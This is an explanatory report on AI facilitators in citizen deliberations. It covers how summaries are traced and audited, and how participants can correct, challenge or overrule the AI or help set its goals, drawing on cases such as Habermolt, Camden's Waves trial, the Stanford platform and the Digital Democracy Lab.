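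There is some evidence that the rules the facilitator cites often don't determine its decisions. The researchers compared two ways of assigning blame for poor decisions. Blaming every cited rule would have faulted 27 of 38 citations, while another LLM that assessed each cited rule separately blamed only 5. Those assessments are also a model's judgement, so they don't prove which rules drove the decisions, but they are a good reason not to assume that a cited rule caused the decision.

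In a more direct test, similar to a knockout experiment, researchers could delete the rule the facilitator cited for staying silent and rerun the same moment of the stored conversation several times. If the facilitator still stayed silent, the rule was probably not needed for that decision. Researchers could also lengthen the gaps between messages and check whether the facilitator still described the conversation as fast.

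Deleting rules one at a time would raise the same problem as with Dana and Eli. Three of the 53 rules require the facilitator to wait when one participant has just asked another a question. Deleting only one of them might change nothing because the other two would remain, so researchers would have to delete all three to see their effect.

### What tracing costs participants

Detailed links can reveal who said what. Rosa's objection contains information about her health, and her neighbours would probably recognise it even without her name. Zaghouani warns that tracing each clause may discourage people from speaking candidly, and suggests deleting unneeded data after the deliberation and letting participants choose who can see the links. Organisers could also let Rosa see everything her own contribution influenced, while others see only how many people's contributions support a clause. This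 would protect her, but the others could not check the summary against her words.

A second problem is the amount of reading. A one-page summary might contain twenty clauses, and three sources for each would add sixty excerpts. The facilitators whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed cautioned that too much text could overwhelm participants who review AI summaries. Showing people their own contribution first and letting them open the rest would help. Those who never open the rest will miss errors that affect other people, so somebody else has to check for those errors.

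People may also try to manipulate the links. A campaign group could submit many versions of its proposal so that the record shows it as the main source of a clause. It could also take credit away from others by copying their proposals. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which considers how to divide payments among publishers whose articles an AI uses, shows how fragile credit can be when it depends on being the only source of a fact. A publisher loses that status as soon as another carries the same fact, and software that fails to recognise two wordings of a fact as the same can wrongly treat a publisher as the only source. Sharing credit equally is less sensitive to these errors.

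Zaghouani proposes testing for such manipulation by adding paraphrases to the contributions, which should change the three main sources of a clause by less than 10 percent. Knockout tests might also help, since influence on the text is harder to fake than resemblance to it, but Zaghouani accepts that determined participants could still get around them.

An organiser can also game the scores. Zaghouani's system would use coverage to choose among draft statements as well as to issue warnings. It might then favour drafts that include a vague phrase for every theme, such as "accessible to all". Such phrases raise the score without committing anyone to keeping Rosa's route to the pharmacy open.

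### What an auditor could check

An independent auditor could look for patterns in the logs from many sessions. Suppose a facilitator invited 120 of 200 quiet younger people to speak, but only 80 of 200 quiet older people. An older person who received no invitation would have no reason to suspect unequal treatment, since many younger people received none either. The auditor would easily see the difference in the combined logs, and could check the entries for silent moments to see which rules the facilitator had cited.

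An auditor could also confirm which system the organisers used. The GUIDE researchers did this for their own study by comparing rule numbers. All 53 rules in the final list appeared in the logs of the live discussions, while the next most similar list matched only 76 percent. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes records that would let auditors identify the evidence for a claim, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved or changed it. With such a record, an auditor could tell whether the AI had dropped Rosa's objection or a staff member had deleted it later.

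Some of this checking could be automated. Zaghouani suggests testing whether every minority theme reaches a minimum match score, every clause has at least one source with a confidence above 0.5, the total erasure score stays below an agreed limit, and participants' challenges received timely replies. The first three tests rely on scores from the system under audit, so the system could pass because its scores are too high. An auditor should recalculate those scores with a different model and have people read a sample of clauses beside their sources. Zaghouani also prefers human raters to LLM judges for deciding whether a statement represents people fairly.

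Auditors also need a standard to compare the logs with. The Open Facilitation Library, a project listed on civictech.guide, publishes descriptions of facilitation methods and a way to check whether AI facilitators follow them.

A log may not be enough to establish who is responsible for a text. *Nobody Did This* (2026) is a plan for a workshop in which groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a complete log of what AI agents did. The groups must work out who first had the central idea and who should answer for it if it proves wrong. The organisers expect that the log will not be enough to answer either question definitively, but they have not yet reported what happened. The organiser of a deliberation can avoid part of this problem by naming a responsible person before the discussion starts.

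Privacy also limits what an audit can find. The GUIDE study replaced real names with animal names and collected no demographic information except occupation. This protected participants, but nobody could use the logs to check whether the facilitator treated older people or women differently. For such a check, organisers would have to collect personal details that the discussion doesn't need and keep them separate from the record that other participants see.

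## How can participants correct, refuse or overrule the facilitator?

Participants can have several powers over an AI facilitator, from correcting how it describes their own view to voting down its text. Organisers have used some of these powers, such as group votes on when to change topic and final votes on a statement. Others, such as a formal procedure for challenging a single clause, have only been proposed. One person can usually exercise the weaker powers alone, but the stronger ones need many people to agree, so a small minority can often object to a text but can't stop it.

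### Six powers, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Power | Who holds it | What it changes | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one's own view | Each participant | The system's record of that person's view | People who don't check |
| Requesting another wording | Each participant | One clause of the shared text | People who preferred the original clause |
| Muting or leaving the AI | Each participant | What that person sees or uses | The same person, if the AI still writes for the whole group |
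| Asking for a human | Each participant, if staff are available | Who deals with the problem | People who are reluctant to ask |
| Group vote to override | A majority, or some other fixed share | A decision by the AI, or a whole draft | Minorities too small to reach the threshold |
| Ratification | The whole group | Whether the text counts as the group's | Outvoted members and people who miss the vote |

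The order is only rough. For example, muting the AI ends its role for one person but changes the group statement less than rewording it would.

*Ratification* is an explicit vote to accept or reject a text before it counts as the group's. The Habermas Machine's last step falls short of this because participants choose between two statements, and one wins even if the group dislikes both.

Ratification is the strongest power for a group, but it gives Rosa little protection if the other thirty-nine residents are content with the summary. The first power in the table would protect her better, as long as somebody acts on her correction.

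### Correcting an AI that speaks for you

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people who aren't there. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then joins discussions, writes opinions and ranks candidate statements, often without consulting the user first. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does.

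Habermolt's users can edit the memory, an opinion, a ranking or a statement that their agent wrote, and they can withdraw an opinion. Every edit triggers a recount. Tessler and colleagues had proposed, but not implemented, a way for people to correct their predicted rankings, and Habermolt already offers something very similar.

Hardly anyone uses these powers. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

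The other 83 were not necessarily well represented. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. The comparison isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who agree to be interviewed may hold more distinctive views. But it suggests that the model's habits were partly replacing users' views.

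Users weren't present when their agents contributed, so they had little chance to notice when an agent misrepresented them. The site sends each user a weekly email about the action most likely to have done so. An LLM picks this action by comparing the agent's actions with its memory of the user, so it could easily miss a mistake in the memory itself.

Correcting the memory also doesn't change an agent's earlier contributions, though it should improve future ones. The site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions, about 15 each, and a user would have to find and correct every affected opinion by hand. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows as the agent does more. They suggest dividing the memory into separate parts and linking each part to the contributions it shaped.

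In a sample of 13 users, most corrections updated the agent's memory, but this doesn't show that any correction changed a winning statement.

People may be more likely to correct an AI while they are still in the room. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultation specialist's blog post, describes software sold by Dembrane, a Dutch company. Participants record their small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes them, identifies themes and can produce an analysis before anyone leaves. Participants can then check, challenge and refine the analysis. Rosa would see that her pharmacy was missing while her neighbours still remembered what she had said.

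Dembrane claims its software has been used in almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years, but these figures don't show how often participants correct it. Consultation Guru gives no example of a challenge that changed an analysis, so the in-room check is promising but has no published evidence of its effect here. Dembrane could provide some by comparing each analysis before and after participants discuss it.

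### Why opting out works for an assistant but not for a summary

Opting out is easy when an AI serves one person. In the London borough of Camden, members of a residents' panel on social care could question KnowMore, an AI tool that answered from a fixed set of documents. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that very few did. Some had no time, some didn't find it useful and others weren't confident using it. They may have missed some information, but their choice didn't affect anyone else or disrupt the discussion.

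A facilitator that posts to the whole group is harder for one member to refuse. In the charity experiment, the AI often repeated the splits that participants had proposed. A member who muted it would no longer be distracted by those messages, but the other two might still bargain from the figures in them, so the AI could still influence her indirectly.

With a summary, opting out can make matters worse. If the organisers keep Rosa's remarks away from the AI, the summary will omit her pharmacy. They could instead have a staff member summarise her remarks and add that summary to the AI's text. Rosa would then be better represented, but the AI would still determine how the other thirty-nine people are described, and the council would read the page as the view of all forty. Withdrawing an opinion from Habermolt has a similar drawback, because the group's statement stands and the person who withdrew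 no longer influences it.

Participants can properly refuse an AI summary only if the whole group refuses it or someone writes a second summary without AI. An organiser who lets individuals opt out should therefore say what happens to their contributions.

### Challenging one clause

Zaghouani proposes a procedure for changing a shared text without rejecting all of it. Like the rest of the design, it is untested.

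In the paper's example, 200 people deliberate about urban transport, and the software sorts their contributions into five themes. Twelve people argue for disability access. The AI's draft statement mentions "inclusive design" in its third clause, but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the group's main concern. The closest match between the draft and this theme is 0.52, well below the 0.7 at which the system gives a warning. The challenge then proceeds as follows:

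1. One of the twelve flags the clause, attaches her original contribution and explains the problem in up to 100 words.
2. The system generates three alternative wordings.
3. A knockout test confirms that the group's contributions influenced the clause.
4. The participant chooses one of the alternatives.
5. The system scores the new statement and logs the change.

All of this happens within one round and without a facilitator, although a facilitator can review it.

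The second step may not give the twelve what they want. The design calls for alternatives that vary the wording but keep the links to the same sources, which works when a sentence is clumsy. But here a demand is missing, and changing "inclusive design" to "design for everyone" wouldn't add it. The procedure would be stronger if the participant could write her own clause.

The last step raises a harder question, about what happens when the participant and the scoring formula disagree. The system scores a statement like this:

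Score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

*Endorsement* is the system's prediction of how many people will support the text. *Diversity* measures how well the text matches minority themes, *coverage* measures how well it matches all themes, and *erasure* is a penalty for omitted critiques. The four weights (α, β, γ and δ) add up to 1.

Suppose the new clause promises wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the system predicts that the cost will put some people off. All the figures below are invented except the 0.52:

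| Measure | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Diversity | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Erasure | 0.41 | 0.17 |

With equal weights of 0.25, the statement's score rises from 0.42 to 0.54. But if endorsement has a weight of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.67.

Zaghouani doesn't say what happens after a lower score. If the system rejects the new clause, the participant could only request a change, not make one. If it accepts the clause, one person has changed a statement meant to represent 200 people, and most of them may not know. A reasonable compromise would be to accept the change provisionally and show it to everyone before the final vote.

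### Twelve objectors and a threshold of forty

Under the proposal, each participant can normally make three challenges per round. People from underrepresented groups get more, and Zaghouani suggests this formula:

Challenges per person = 3 + 2 × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the group's share of representation. If that means its share of participants, *p* is 12 ÷ 200, or 0.06, for the disability-access group, and each member gets 3 + 2 × 0.94 = 4.88 challenges.

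The formula gives each member 4.88 challenges, so the actual limit depends on rounding. Rounding up allows five each, or 60 for the group, while rounding down allows four each, the same number the formula would give someone in a group of 100.

Even 60 challenges don't amount to a veto, because participants need a minimum level of support to make the system reconsider an output. Zaghouani suggests 20 percent of active participants, which is 40 people if all 200 are active. The twelve can object to many clauses, but they would need 28 more supporters to force reconsideration.

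Under the proposal, a single facilitator can veto any output by giving a documented reason, but forty participants can only trigger another review, after which the same text might come back. Only staff can therefore cancel a text before the final vote.

Lowering the threshold to 6 percent would let the disability-access group force reconsideration by itself. It would also let any other twelve people do so, and 200 participants could form sixteen separate groups of that size. A narrower rule might work better, under which the organisers could reopen only a clause that most members of a theme said misrepresented them. This would still rely on software to assign people to themes, and it would not help a person like Rosa who is alone in raising a point.

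The proposed ratification process has three stages. A randomly chosen subset of participants reviews the text, the organisers revise it, and then everyone votes, with a minimum turnout. Random choice is fair on average, but it can easily miss a small group. If 20 of the 200 participants review the text, there is about a 27 percent chance that they will include no one from a group of twelve. The statement could then pass the final vote with 94 percent support even if all twelve objected. Organisers could reduce this risk by reserving places on the review panel for participants whose themes the draft matches least well.

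### Group votes on the Stanford platform

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform gives groups some control over its automated moderator. It hosts video discussions, ideally among 8 to 15 people, and needs no human moderator in the room. As *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) explains, participants join a visible queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. Anyone can propose moving to the next item on the agenda, and the moderator moves on if a majority agrees or time runs out. Participants can also tell the software whether to block someone, according to the review *Reason Against the Machine* (2021).

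The vote to move on lets the group overrule the software and end a topic early. But it covers only the pace of the discussion and not, for example, the length of turns. A majority can also use the vote against other participants. In a group of twelve, seven people can close a topic that five still want to discuss.

Blocking needs even more care because it overrules a person rather than the AI. *Reason Against the Machine* warns that excessive moderation can exclude underrepresented groups or lead people to censor themselves, which may make the process seem less fair. A majority that can silence an unpopular speaker could cause the same harm.

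Individuals have some choice too. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the platform, explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it sends quiet people private messages encouraging them to speak, sometimes suggesting arguments that the group has discussed least. A participant can ignore the suggestion without the others noticing. She can also reach a human organiser through a helpdesk during the discussion, although the value of this depends on what the staff have the authority to change.

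More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff and colleagues report that participants were about as satisfied with one online deliberation as with an in-person deliberation on a comparable topic. They also describe a randomised trial in Finland, in which opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in person with a human moderator, and on an ordinary video call with a human moderator. An audio-only trial in Nepal produced mostly similar results.

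This is good evidence that groups can manage without a human moderator in each room. But the trials tested the platform as a whole, so they don't show whether the votes helped. Comparing groups that can vote to move on with groups that can't would show what effect the vote has.

Equal speaking time may also favour confident speakers. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025), Yen-Ting Hsu, who works on deliberation in Taiwan, objects that people with more cultural capital can make a persuasive case faster than others. A group vote is unlikely to correct this if most participants are comfortable with 45-second turns.

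### Who overruled the software in Camden

The Camden panel was part of Waves, a trial of digital deliberation run by the think tank Demos with several partners. It alternated between large numbers of residents and a small panel:

| Phase | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 residents | Said what would matter most to them if they needed care |
| 2 | 41 panel members | Heard from experts, ranked the priorities and suggested actions |
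| 3 | Over 550 residents | Read a summary and said what the panel should consider next |
| 4 | 30 returning panel members | Wrote and voted on a set of expectations |

Camden Council overruled the software several times. In the first phase, residents used Remesh, a survey tool that shows people some of one another's answers and predicts how they would vote on the rest. The council discarded the predicted votes because the provider didn't resolve its technical questions. In the second phase, the panel used PSi, an audio platform meant to run discussions without facilitators. Staff still had to do some of the facilitating, and they checked the AI's analysis by hand. The council concluded that the format was "not fit for our purpose" and held the final phase on Zoom.

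Residents had some influence on that last decision, because they had found PSi harder to use than Zoom. But the organisers had the power to decide, and they had other reasons, including that PSi's voting rounds gave people too little time to consider 71 proposed actions.

Participants might not have demanded the change themselves. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a team member describes listening in on groups that ran their own discussions, some of which were silent at first. One participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word". Even so, between 83 and 93 percent agreed they'd had opportunities to share their ideas. The quietest people are also the least likely to ask for a human facilitator, so organisers can't rely on requests alone.

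The third phase returned to the wider public and gave residents a chance to challenge the project's direction, but few of the original contributors used it. Only 26 percent of third-phase participants, roughly 150 people, had also taken part in the first phase. They made up about one in eight of the original 1,200. The third phase therefore worked mainly as a new consultation, and most of the original contributors never checked what had become of their priorities.

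Their comments may still have made a difference. Camden Council's report on the findings, *We Care* (2026), shows that staff turned the comments into four questions for the panel. One was how to help more people take up activities that prevent ill health and loneliness. In its final text, the panel expects individuals to take preventive action and the council to offer advice on prevention. The comments plausibly influenced this text, although the panel might have reached the same position without them.

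The fourth phase came closest to full ratification. The panel drafted its expectations, revised them and voted, with room for further amendments. Members had agreed on 73 percent as the threshold for consensus, and support for the five sets of expectations ranged from 83 to 97 percent. If all 30 people voted, between one and five withheld support from each set. Afterwards, 93 percent said the outcome fairly reflected the discussion, though some groups had run out of time to settle the wording.

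These votes show that a panel can set its own threshold and apply it. They are weaker evidence of whether people would reject an AI's text, because the panel had developed the text it voted on through its own discussions.

Ratification also didn't bind the council. In January, Camden Council's *Take part in Britain’s largest digital democracy trial* (2026) offered residents "the chance to shape decisions" about social care. In July, the council's cabinet paper *We Care* (2026) asked councillors to "note" the expectations as a foundation for future strategy. This is level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of power, where participants only advise.

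### Delay, flooding and unequal use

Zaghouani sets a target of four hours for reviewing a participant's challenge and sends unresolved disputes to a human facilitator. Four hours is reasonable for an online process that lasts several days, but too long for an evening meeting. Organisers of a live event would need either a check in the room, as with Dembrane, or a second session before the text becomes final.

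The reviewing workload depends on how many challenges participants make. In the transport example, if each of the twelve made all five of their allowed challenges and everyone else made all three of theirs, reviewers would face 624 challenges. At five minutes each, these would take 52 hours, or 13 people working for four hours. If only about 9 percent of participants made one challenge each, a rate similar to Habermolt's, one person could review all 18 in an hour and a half. Organisers can plan for the smaller number but need extra staff on call in case a draft is contentious.

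Limiting the number of challenges per person gives some protection against flooding, but an organised group can submit more by recruiting members. Zaghouani therefore proposes flagging people who submit unusually fast and batches of contributions with suspiciously similar wording. Honest objectors could trigger the second check, for example if the twelve all submitted the same paragraph about wheelchair access. For cases like this, Zaghouani says participants should know the criteria for filtering and be able to appeal. Organisers could also merge identical challenges and record how many people made them, which would save time without discarding anyone's complaint.

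Unequal use of challenges is harder to fix. Zaghouani recognises that people with more time, digital skill or experience of institutions may dominate the appeals. The larger allowance for small groups helps people who would otherwise run out of challenges, but not those who never make one. The allowance also depends on a group's size rather than its disadvantage, so twelve taxi company owners would get the same 4.88 challenges as the twelve people arguing for disability access.

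Under the proposal, organisers would also record how often different groups use challenges and how many are resolved, and ask participants afterwards whether their objections were dealt with properly. This could reveal a problem, but usually too late to help the people who stayed silent.

Before the final vote, the system could show each participant the sentence meant to represent her main point, or tell her that it found none, and ask whether that is right. Participants would then not have to find a form or work up the nerve to complain. Some people would click "yes" without reading, so organisers should first test the question by showing a few volunteers a sentence that misstates their view and counting how many object.

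## Can participants decide what the facilitator is for?

Participants who correct a summary or reject a draft change what the AI has written, but not the goal its developers set. Critics of the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind designed to find agreement, object mostly to that goal. Organisers could give participants a say in the goal by letting them weigh competing aims, edit the AI's instructions or select its sources. The Digital Democracy Lab, a series of four workshops in 2024, let participants choose sources and questions, but its designers still decided what the AI was for.

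### Why amendments leave the goal in place

Suppose the residents discussing the shopping street receive a draft that begins "We want a street that works for everyone." Rosa challenges it, and the system adds "including people who can't walk far". A shopkeeper who opposes the closure also complains, and the system adds "and for local businesses". Both corrections are useful, but the system chooses each new wording based on predicted support, so the statement still doesn't mention that residents disagree about closing the street, and further amendments might only make it longer without fixing that.

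The example card by Ovadya and colleagues gives the Habermas Machine's purpose as producing group statements that "aim to maximize collective endorsement and reflect shared understanding". Participants' critiques can change the drafts, but the system still selects among them by predicting how participants would rank them. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements, although the small groups in their experiments got informative ones.

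Broad support is a sensible goal for neighbours who need a joint letter by Friday, but a poor one if the council wants to know who would lose from the closure and how strongly they object.

### What the critics object to

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine makes agreement a necessary result of deliberation. A group may talk honestly and discover that its positions are irreconcilable. He would count that as a legitimate outcome, but under the system's design, a deliberation that produces no agreed statement has failed.

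The developers named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their words, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Palomo Hernández thinks they misread him. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, people in a discussion don't have to reach agreement, but they need to be open to it, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their own position.

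Palomo Hernández also takes two tests from this tradition. *Fallibility* means that any outcome stays open to later challenge, and *reflexivity* means that people can challenge anything, including the procedure they are using. The Habermas Machine does badly on reflexivity, since its participants can criticise a statement but not the voting rule or the aim. The charge about fallibility is weaker, because a group can reopen a question later.

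He also objects that the system's idea of fairness is utilitarian. It takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy as many as possible, whereas he thinks deliberation should help people work out what to want. Part of this objection applies only to the 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement. But both versions use preferences as inputs, and participants never have to defend theirs to one another.

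The choice of questions also matters. The developers' starting examples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, where "further" suggests that taxes have already risen a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that organisers could use the system with questions the participants choose. DeepMind had not released the system to the public, so he worked from published descriptions and criticises its design rather than how groups behave when they use it.

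Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also examines the system using Habermas's theory, but more sympathetically. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but objects specifically to using it to generate consensus. Volpe questions what kind of agreement this produces, whether it includes everyone's moral outlook, and what idea of rationality it presupposes. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another. If forty residents endorse a sentence because software produced wording that none of them minded, their agreement is weaker than if they had persuaded one another.

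Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They argue that technosolutionism, the habit of treating political problems as faults that technology can fix, takes the conflict out of politics and bypasses the collective actors, such as parties and trade unions, through which large numbers of people can exert pressure. They add that it leaves nobody asking who owns the AI and who profits from it. They want democracy to turn towards mass politics, and they doubt whether small, selected assemblies are the right place to invest.

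In *Emancipation cannot be programmed* (2020), Alnemr argues that an online discussion built by experts may be undemocratic even if it scores well on deliberative ideals, because citizens had no part in designing it and cannot scrutinise the algorithms. Alnemr proposes democratising the design of such systems, including chatbots that act as facilitators.

Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, recount a case from Alnemr's later doctoral thesis in which an algorithm helped choose the members of the Global Assembly and excluded people from Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness. Climate change threatens those states more than almost anywhere else. An algorithm can give everyone in the world a similar chance of selection and still leave out the people with the most to lose, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters.

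### Would a different voting rule answer them?

Tessler and colleagues offer two replies. An organiser could change the rule that combines the rankings to one that amplifies minority voices. Common ground also need not mean agreement on the issue itself, because a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They add that the AI's texts are proposals for people to refine, approve or reject.

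The reply about recording disagreement answers Palomo Hernández's main objection well. Residents who can't agree about the closure might all accept an accurate account of their dispute, and the council would learn more from it than from "a street that works for everyone". However, the statements in the 2024 experiments expressed shared views, in the style of "We believe". A candid account of a dispute would also have to beat smoother drafts in an election based on predictions of what people will like. It could win, but the developers have not shown that it would.

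Changing the voting rule changes whose predicted preferences count more, but the system still searches for the text people will like best. For example, a rule that protects the least satisfied person would favour drafts that nobody strongly dislikes, and a vague draft may fit that description better than a frank one.

Neither reply helps much with Volpe's concern, since people who never exchange reasons won't start just because the software counts their opinions differently. An organiser could address that concern by holding a discussion before or after the system drafts anything. No new rule would satisfy Oleart and Palomo Hernández, because they dispute the whole enterprise. The replies make Alnemr's objection more pressing, because someone has to set an adjustable goal, and in the experiments the developers set it.

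### Setting the weights before the discussion

Zaghouani's untested design would give participants a share in that choice. Its scoring formula has adjustable weights for endorsement, coverage, minority views and erased critiques, and Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on an acceptable range for each. They would sign a "deliberation constitution" that records the ranges and when anyone may adjust the weights within them. A technique called PARM could then apply new weights without retraining the model.

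An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the system has drafted two statements about the street:

- **Statement A:** "We want a safer, more pleasant street with good access for everyone."
- **Statement B:** "Most of us support closing the street to cars. We disagree about whether disabled residents should be exempt."

They score as follows, leaving out the penalty for erasure to keep the sums short:

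| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Minority views | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights (endorsement, coverage, minority views) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | A |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.76 | B |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the goal, since the residents' opinions and the predictions are the same in both.

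The tie in the middle row matters for a constitution that fixes ranges instead of exact weights. If the other two weights are always equal, B wins throughout when residents let the weight on endorsement vary between 0.3 and 0.5, but with a range of 0.5 to 0.7, whoever picks the exact weight also picks the winner. Zaghouani would let facilitators shift the weights during the process, for instance towards minority views in early rounds and endorsement in the last. That is reasonable, but with a wide range it would let the facilitator decide the outcome when the group settles its text.

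Residents could easily say which of two statements they would rather send to the council, but few could say whether they want a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Organisers could show them several pairs of statements on an unrelated topic, find weights that reproduce most of their choices, and publish the choices and the weights.

### Instructions and sources

Changing the weights only changes which of the existing drafts is selected. If the model writes 32 versions of Statement A, no choice of weights will produce Statement B, so the drafting instructions matter at least as much. Zaghouani would require every draft to include at least one minority critique and a "tension" line naming an unresolved conflict of values. The selected statement would then record disagreement even if participants would have preferred one that left it out.

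Instructions are also easier to discuss than weights, because they are in ordinary language. The organisers could put two sentences on a screen before the evening begins: "Write a statement that as many residents as possible will support" and "Describe what residents agree on, where they differ and how many are on each side". Forty people can read both in a few seconds and vote on which to use. If the organisers only published their own choice, residents could object, but they would still need someone willing to change it.

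The AI's sources also limit what it can contribute, though less obviously. A chatbot that answers residents' questions using only traffic studies will provide little information about disabled access. Participants who choose the documents therefore influence which considerations come up at all, even if they never change the AI's goal.

### The Digital Democracy Lab

Ohren and colleagues tried several of these ideas with people. Their approach, *democracy-in-the-loop*, responds to two older ones. In a *human-in-the-loop* system, one operator supervises the AI but often lacks the power to question its basic assumptions. *Society-in-the-loop* builds society's values into the system, usually on the assumption that society has a single set of them. In democracy-in-the-loop, a deliberating group oversees the AI and adjusts it while using it.

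The approach relies on *meaningful frictions*, intentional obstacles that slow people down so they think about the technology. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* similarly warns that too much automation could remove the productive friction that makes deliberation valuable.

Ohren and colleagues tested the approach as part of an EU-funded project called Knowledge Technologies for Democracy. All four workshops took place in 2024 and considered how the EU could support a fair transition for workers as AI spreads:

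| City | Date | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 15 October | About 30, half of them from policymaking bodies and most of the rest from civil society | 2.5 hours |
| Kraków | 25 October | 16 economics students | 5 hours |
| Madrid | 29 October | 12 people aged 18 to 70, recruited through an NGO | 5 hours |
| Dublin | 13 November | 12 people from technology and design | 2.5 hours |

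People met face to face, with human facilitators. The AI was a chatbot called the Demonstrator, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and a fixed collection of documents to answer as an "expert". It supplied information and drafted policy one-pagers, but it did not run the discussion or write statements for the group.

Each participant first took a 30-question quiz about technology, society and economics. The software then assigned them one of eight personas, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", which influenced how it framed its answers. Commercial systems usually hide their profiling from users, so the designers made it visible and invited participants to discuss it. Many disliked the personas, which they found oversimplified and polarising, and some suggested that future tools look for shared values instead.

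The designers also disclosed the Demonstrator's 30 sources (ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten pieces of journalism) and let participants select among them. Participants in Kraków dismissed material from government agencies, while those in Madrid were more hesitant about the news media. This suggests that a single set of documents may not seem balanced to participants in every country.

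Participants could question the chatbot only as a group. They had to agree on a single prompt, which a facilitator typed in, and everyone saw the answer on a shared screen. In several sessions, people began to discuss what they really wanted to know instead of going straight to policy recommendations. They argued about wording and the assumptions behind it.

The chatbot's answers were deliberately flat and technocratic because Ohren and colleagues wanted to counter people's tendency to trust text that sounds expert. Participants did question omissions, contradictions and the weight given to different sources. In Madrid and Kraków they also asked about problems in their own cities, but the chatbot could not answer these questions.

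Participants had real influence over what the AI read and what it was asked, but much less over its purpose. The designers picked the topic, the 30 documents, the personas, the tone and the "frictions", the points where the process would slow down. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that participants cannot change the whole design, and that frictions are never neutral, because whoever defines them holds power and could use them to manipulate people. They propose making the design choices visible and, where possible, adjustable.

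### How strong is the lab's evidence?

The findings come from field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators after each workshop. These are suitable for finding out what went wrong and which features started arguments. They are much weaker evidence of what the frictions achieved, because the people who judged the workshops had helped design or run them, and the article reports no survey of participants.

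The workshops also had no comparison group. Ohren and colleagues conclude that participants valued transparency and contestability over seamless efficiency, but no participant used a seamless version. The collective prompt wasn't compared with an alternative either. A group that had to agree on one question for a human expert might have had just as thoughtful a conversation, in which case the benefit would come from having to agree rather than from the AI. Giving half the groups private chatbots, and others a human expert, would separate these explanations.

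The article's account of participants' reactions is also not quite consistent. It says that they met both planned and accidental obstacles with curiosity rather than frustration, but elsewhere describes some of the software's faults as "more frustrating than fruitful". The roughly 70 participants included many students, policy professionals and technology workers, who may enjoy probing an AI system more than most people do. No decision depended on the result, so the workshops can't show whether people would stay patient when they had something to lose.

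### The case against letting participants choose

The most obvious objection is the time this takes. Low and colleagues point out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read and write. If they spend an evening on the weights, they have less time to discuss the street. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed the way it allocates donated kidneys. After complaints that the old system was unfair to some patients, years of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

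That may be acceptable for a rule that decides who gets a kidney, but it would be excessive for one page about a shopping street. A city could spread the effort across a series of discussions by asking a panel of residents to set the goal once and review it each year. Those who join later would work under a goal that other people chose, though those people would be residents rather than a software company.

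Expertise is a second difficulty. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that even democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Forty residents with one free evening are unlikely to do better without help. The lab depended on skilled facilitators, and Ohren and colleagues say such facilitators must be able to question the technology as rigorously as the policy. But choosing a goal takes less technical knowledge than checking whether a system meets it, so Rosa can prefer Statement B without understanding a reward model.

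The most serious problem is that a majority could choose a goal that favors its own side. Suppose 30 of the 40 residents want a quick, united message and vote to give endorsement a weight of 0.8. Statement A wins, and so will every later statement like it. Losing a vote on the goal is therefore worse for Rosa than losing a vote on one text. The majority can also say that the process was democratic from the start.

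A guaranteed minimum weight for minority views would limit this. In the example, with a minimum of 0.35, B would win however the residents divided the rest. Voting on the weights before anyone knows the topic would also help, because people couldn't tell whether they would be in the minority.

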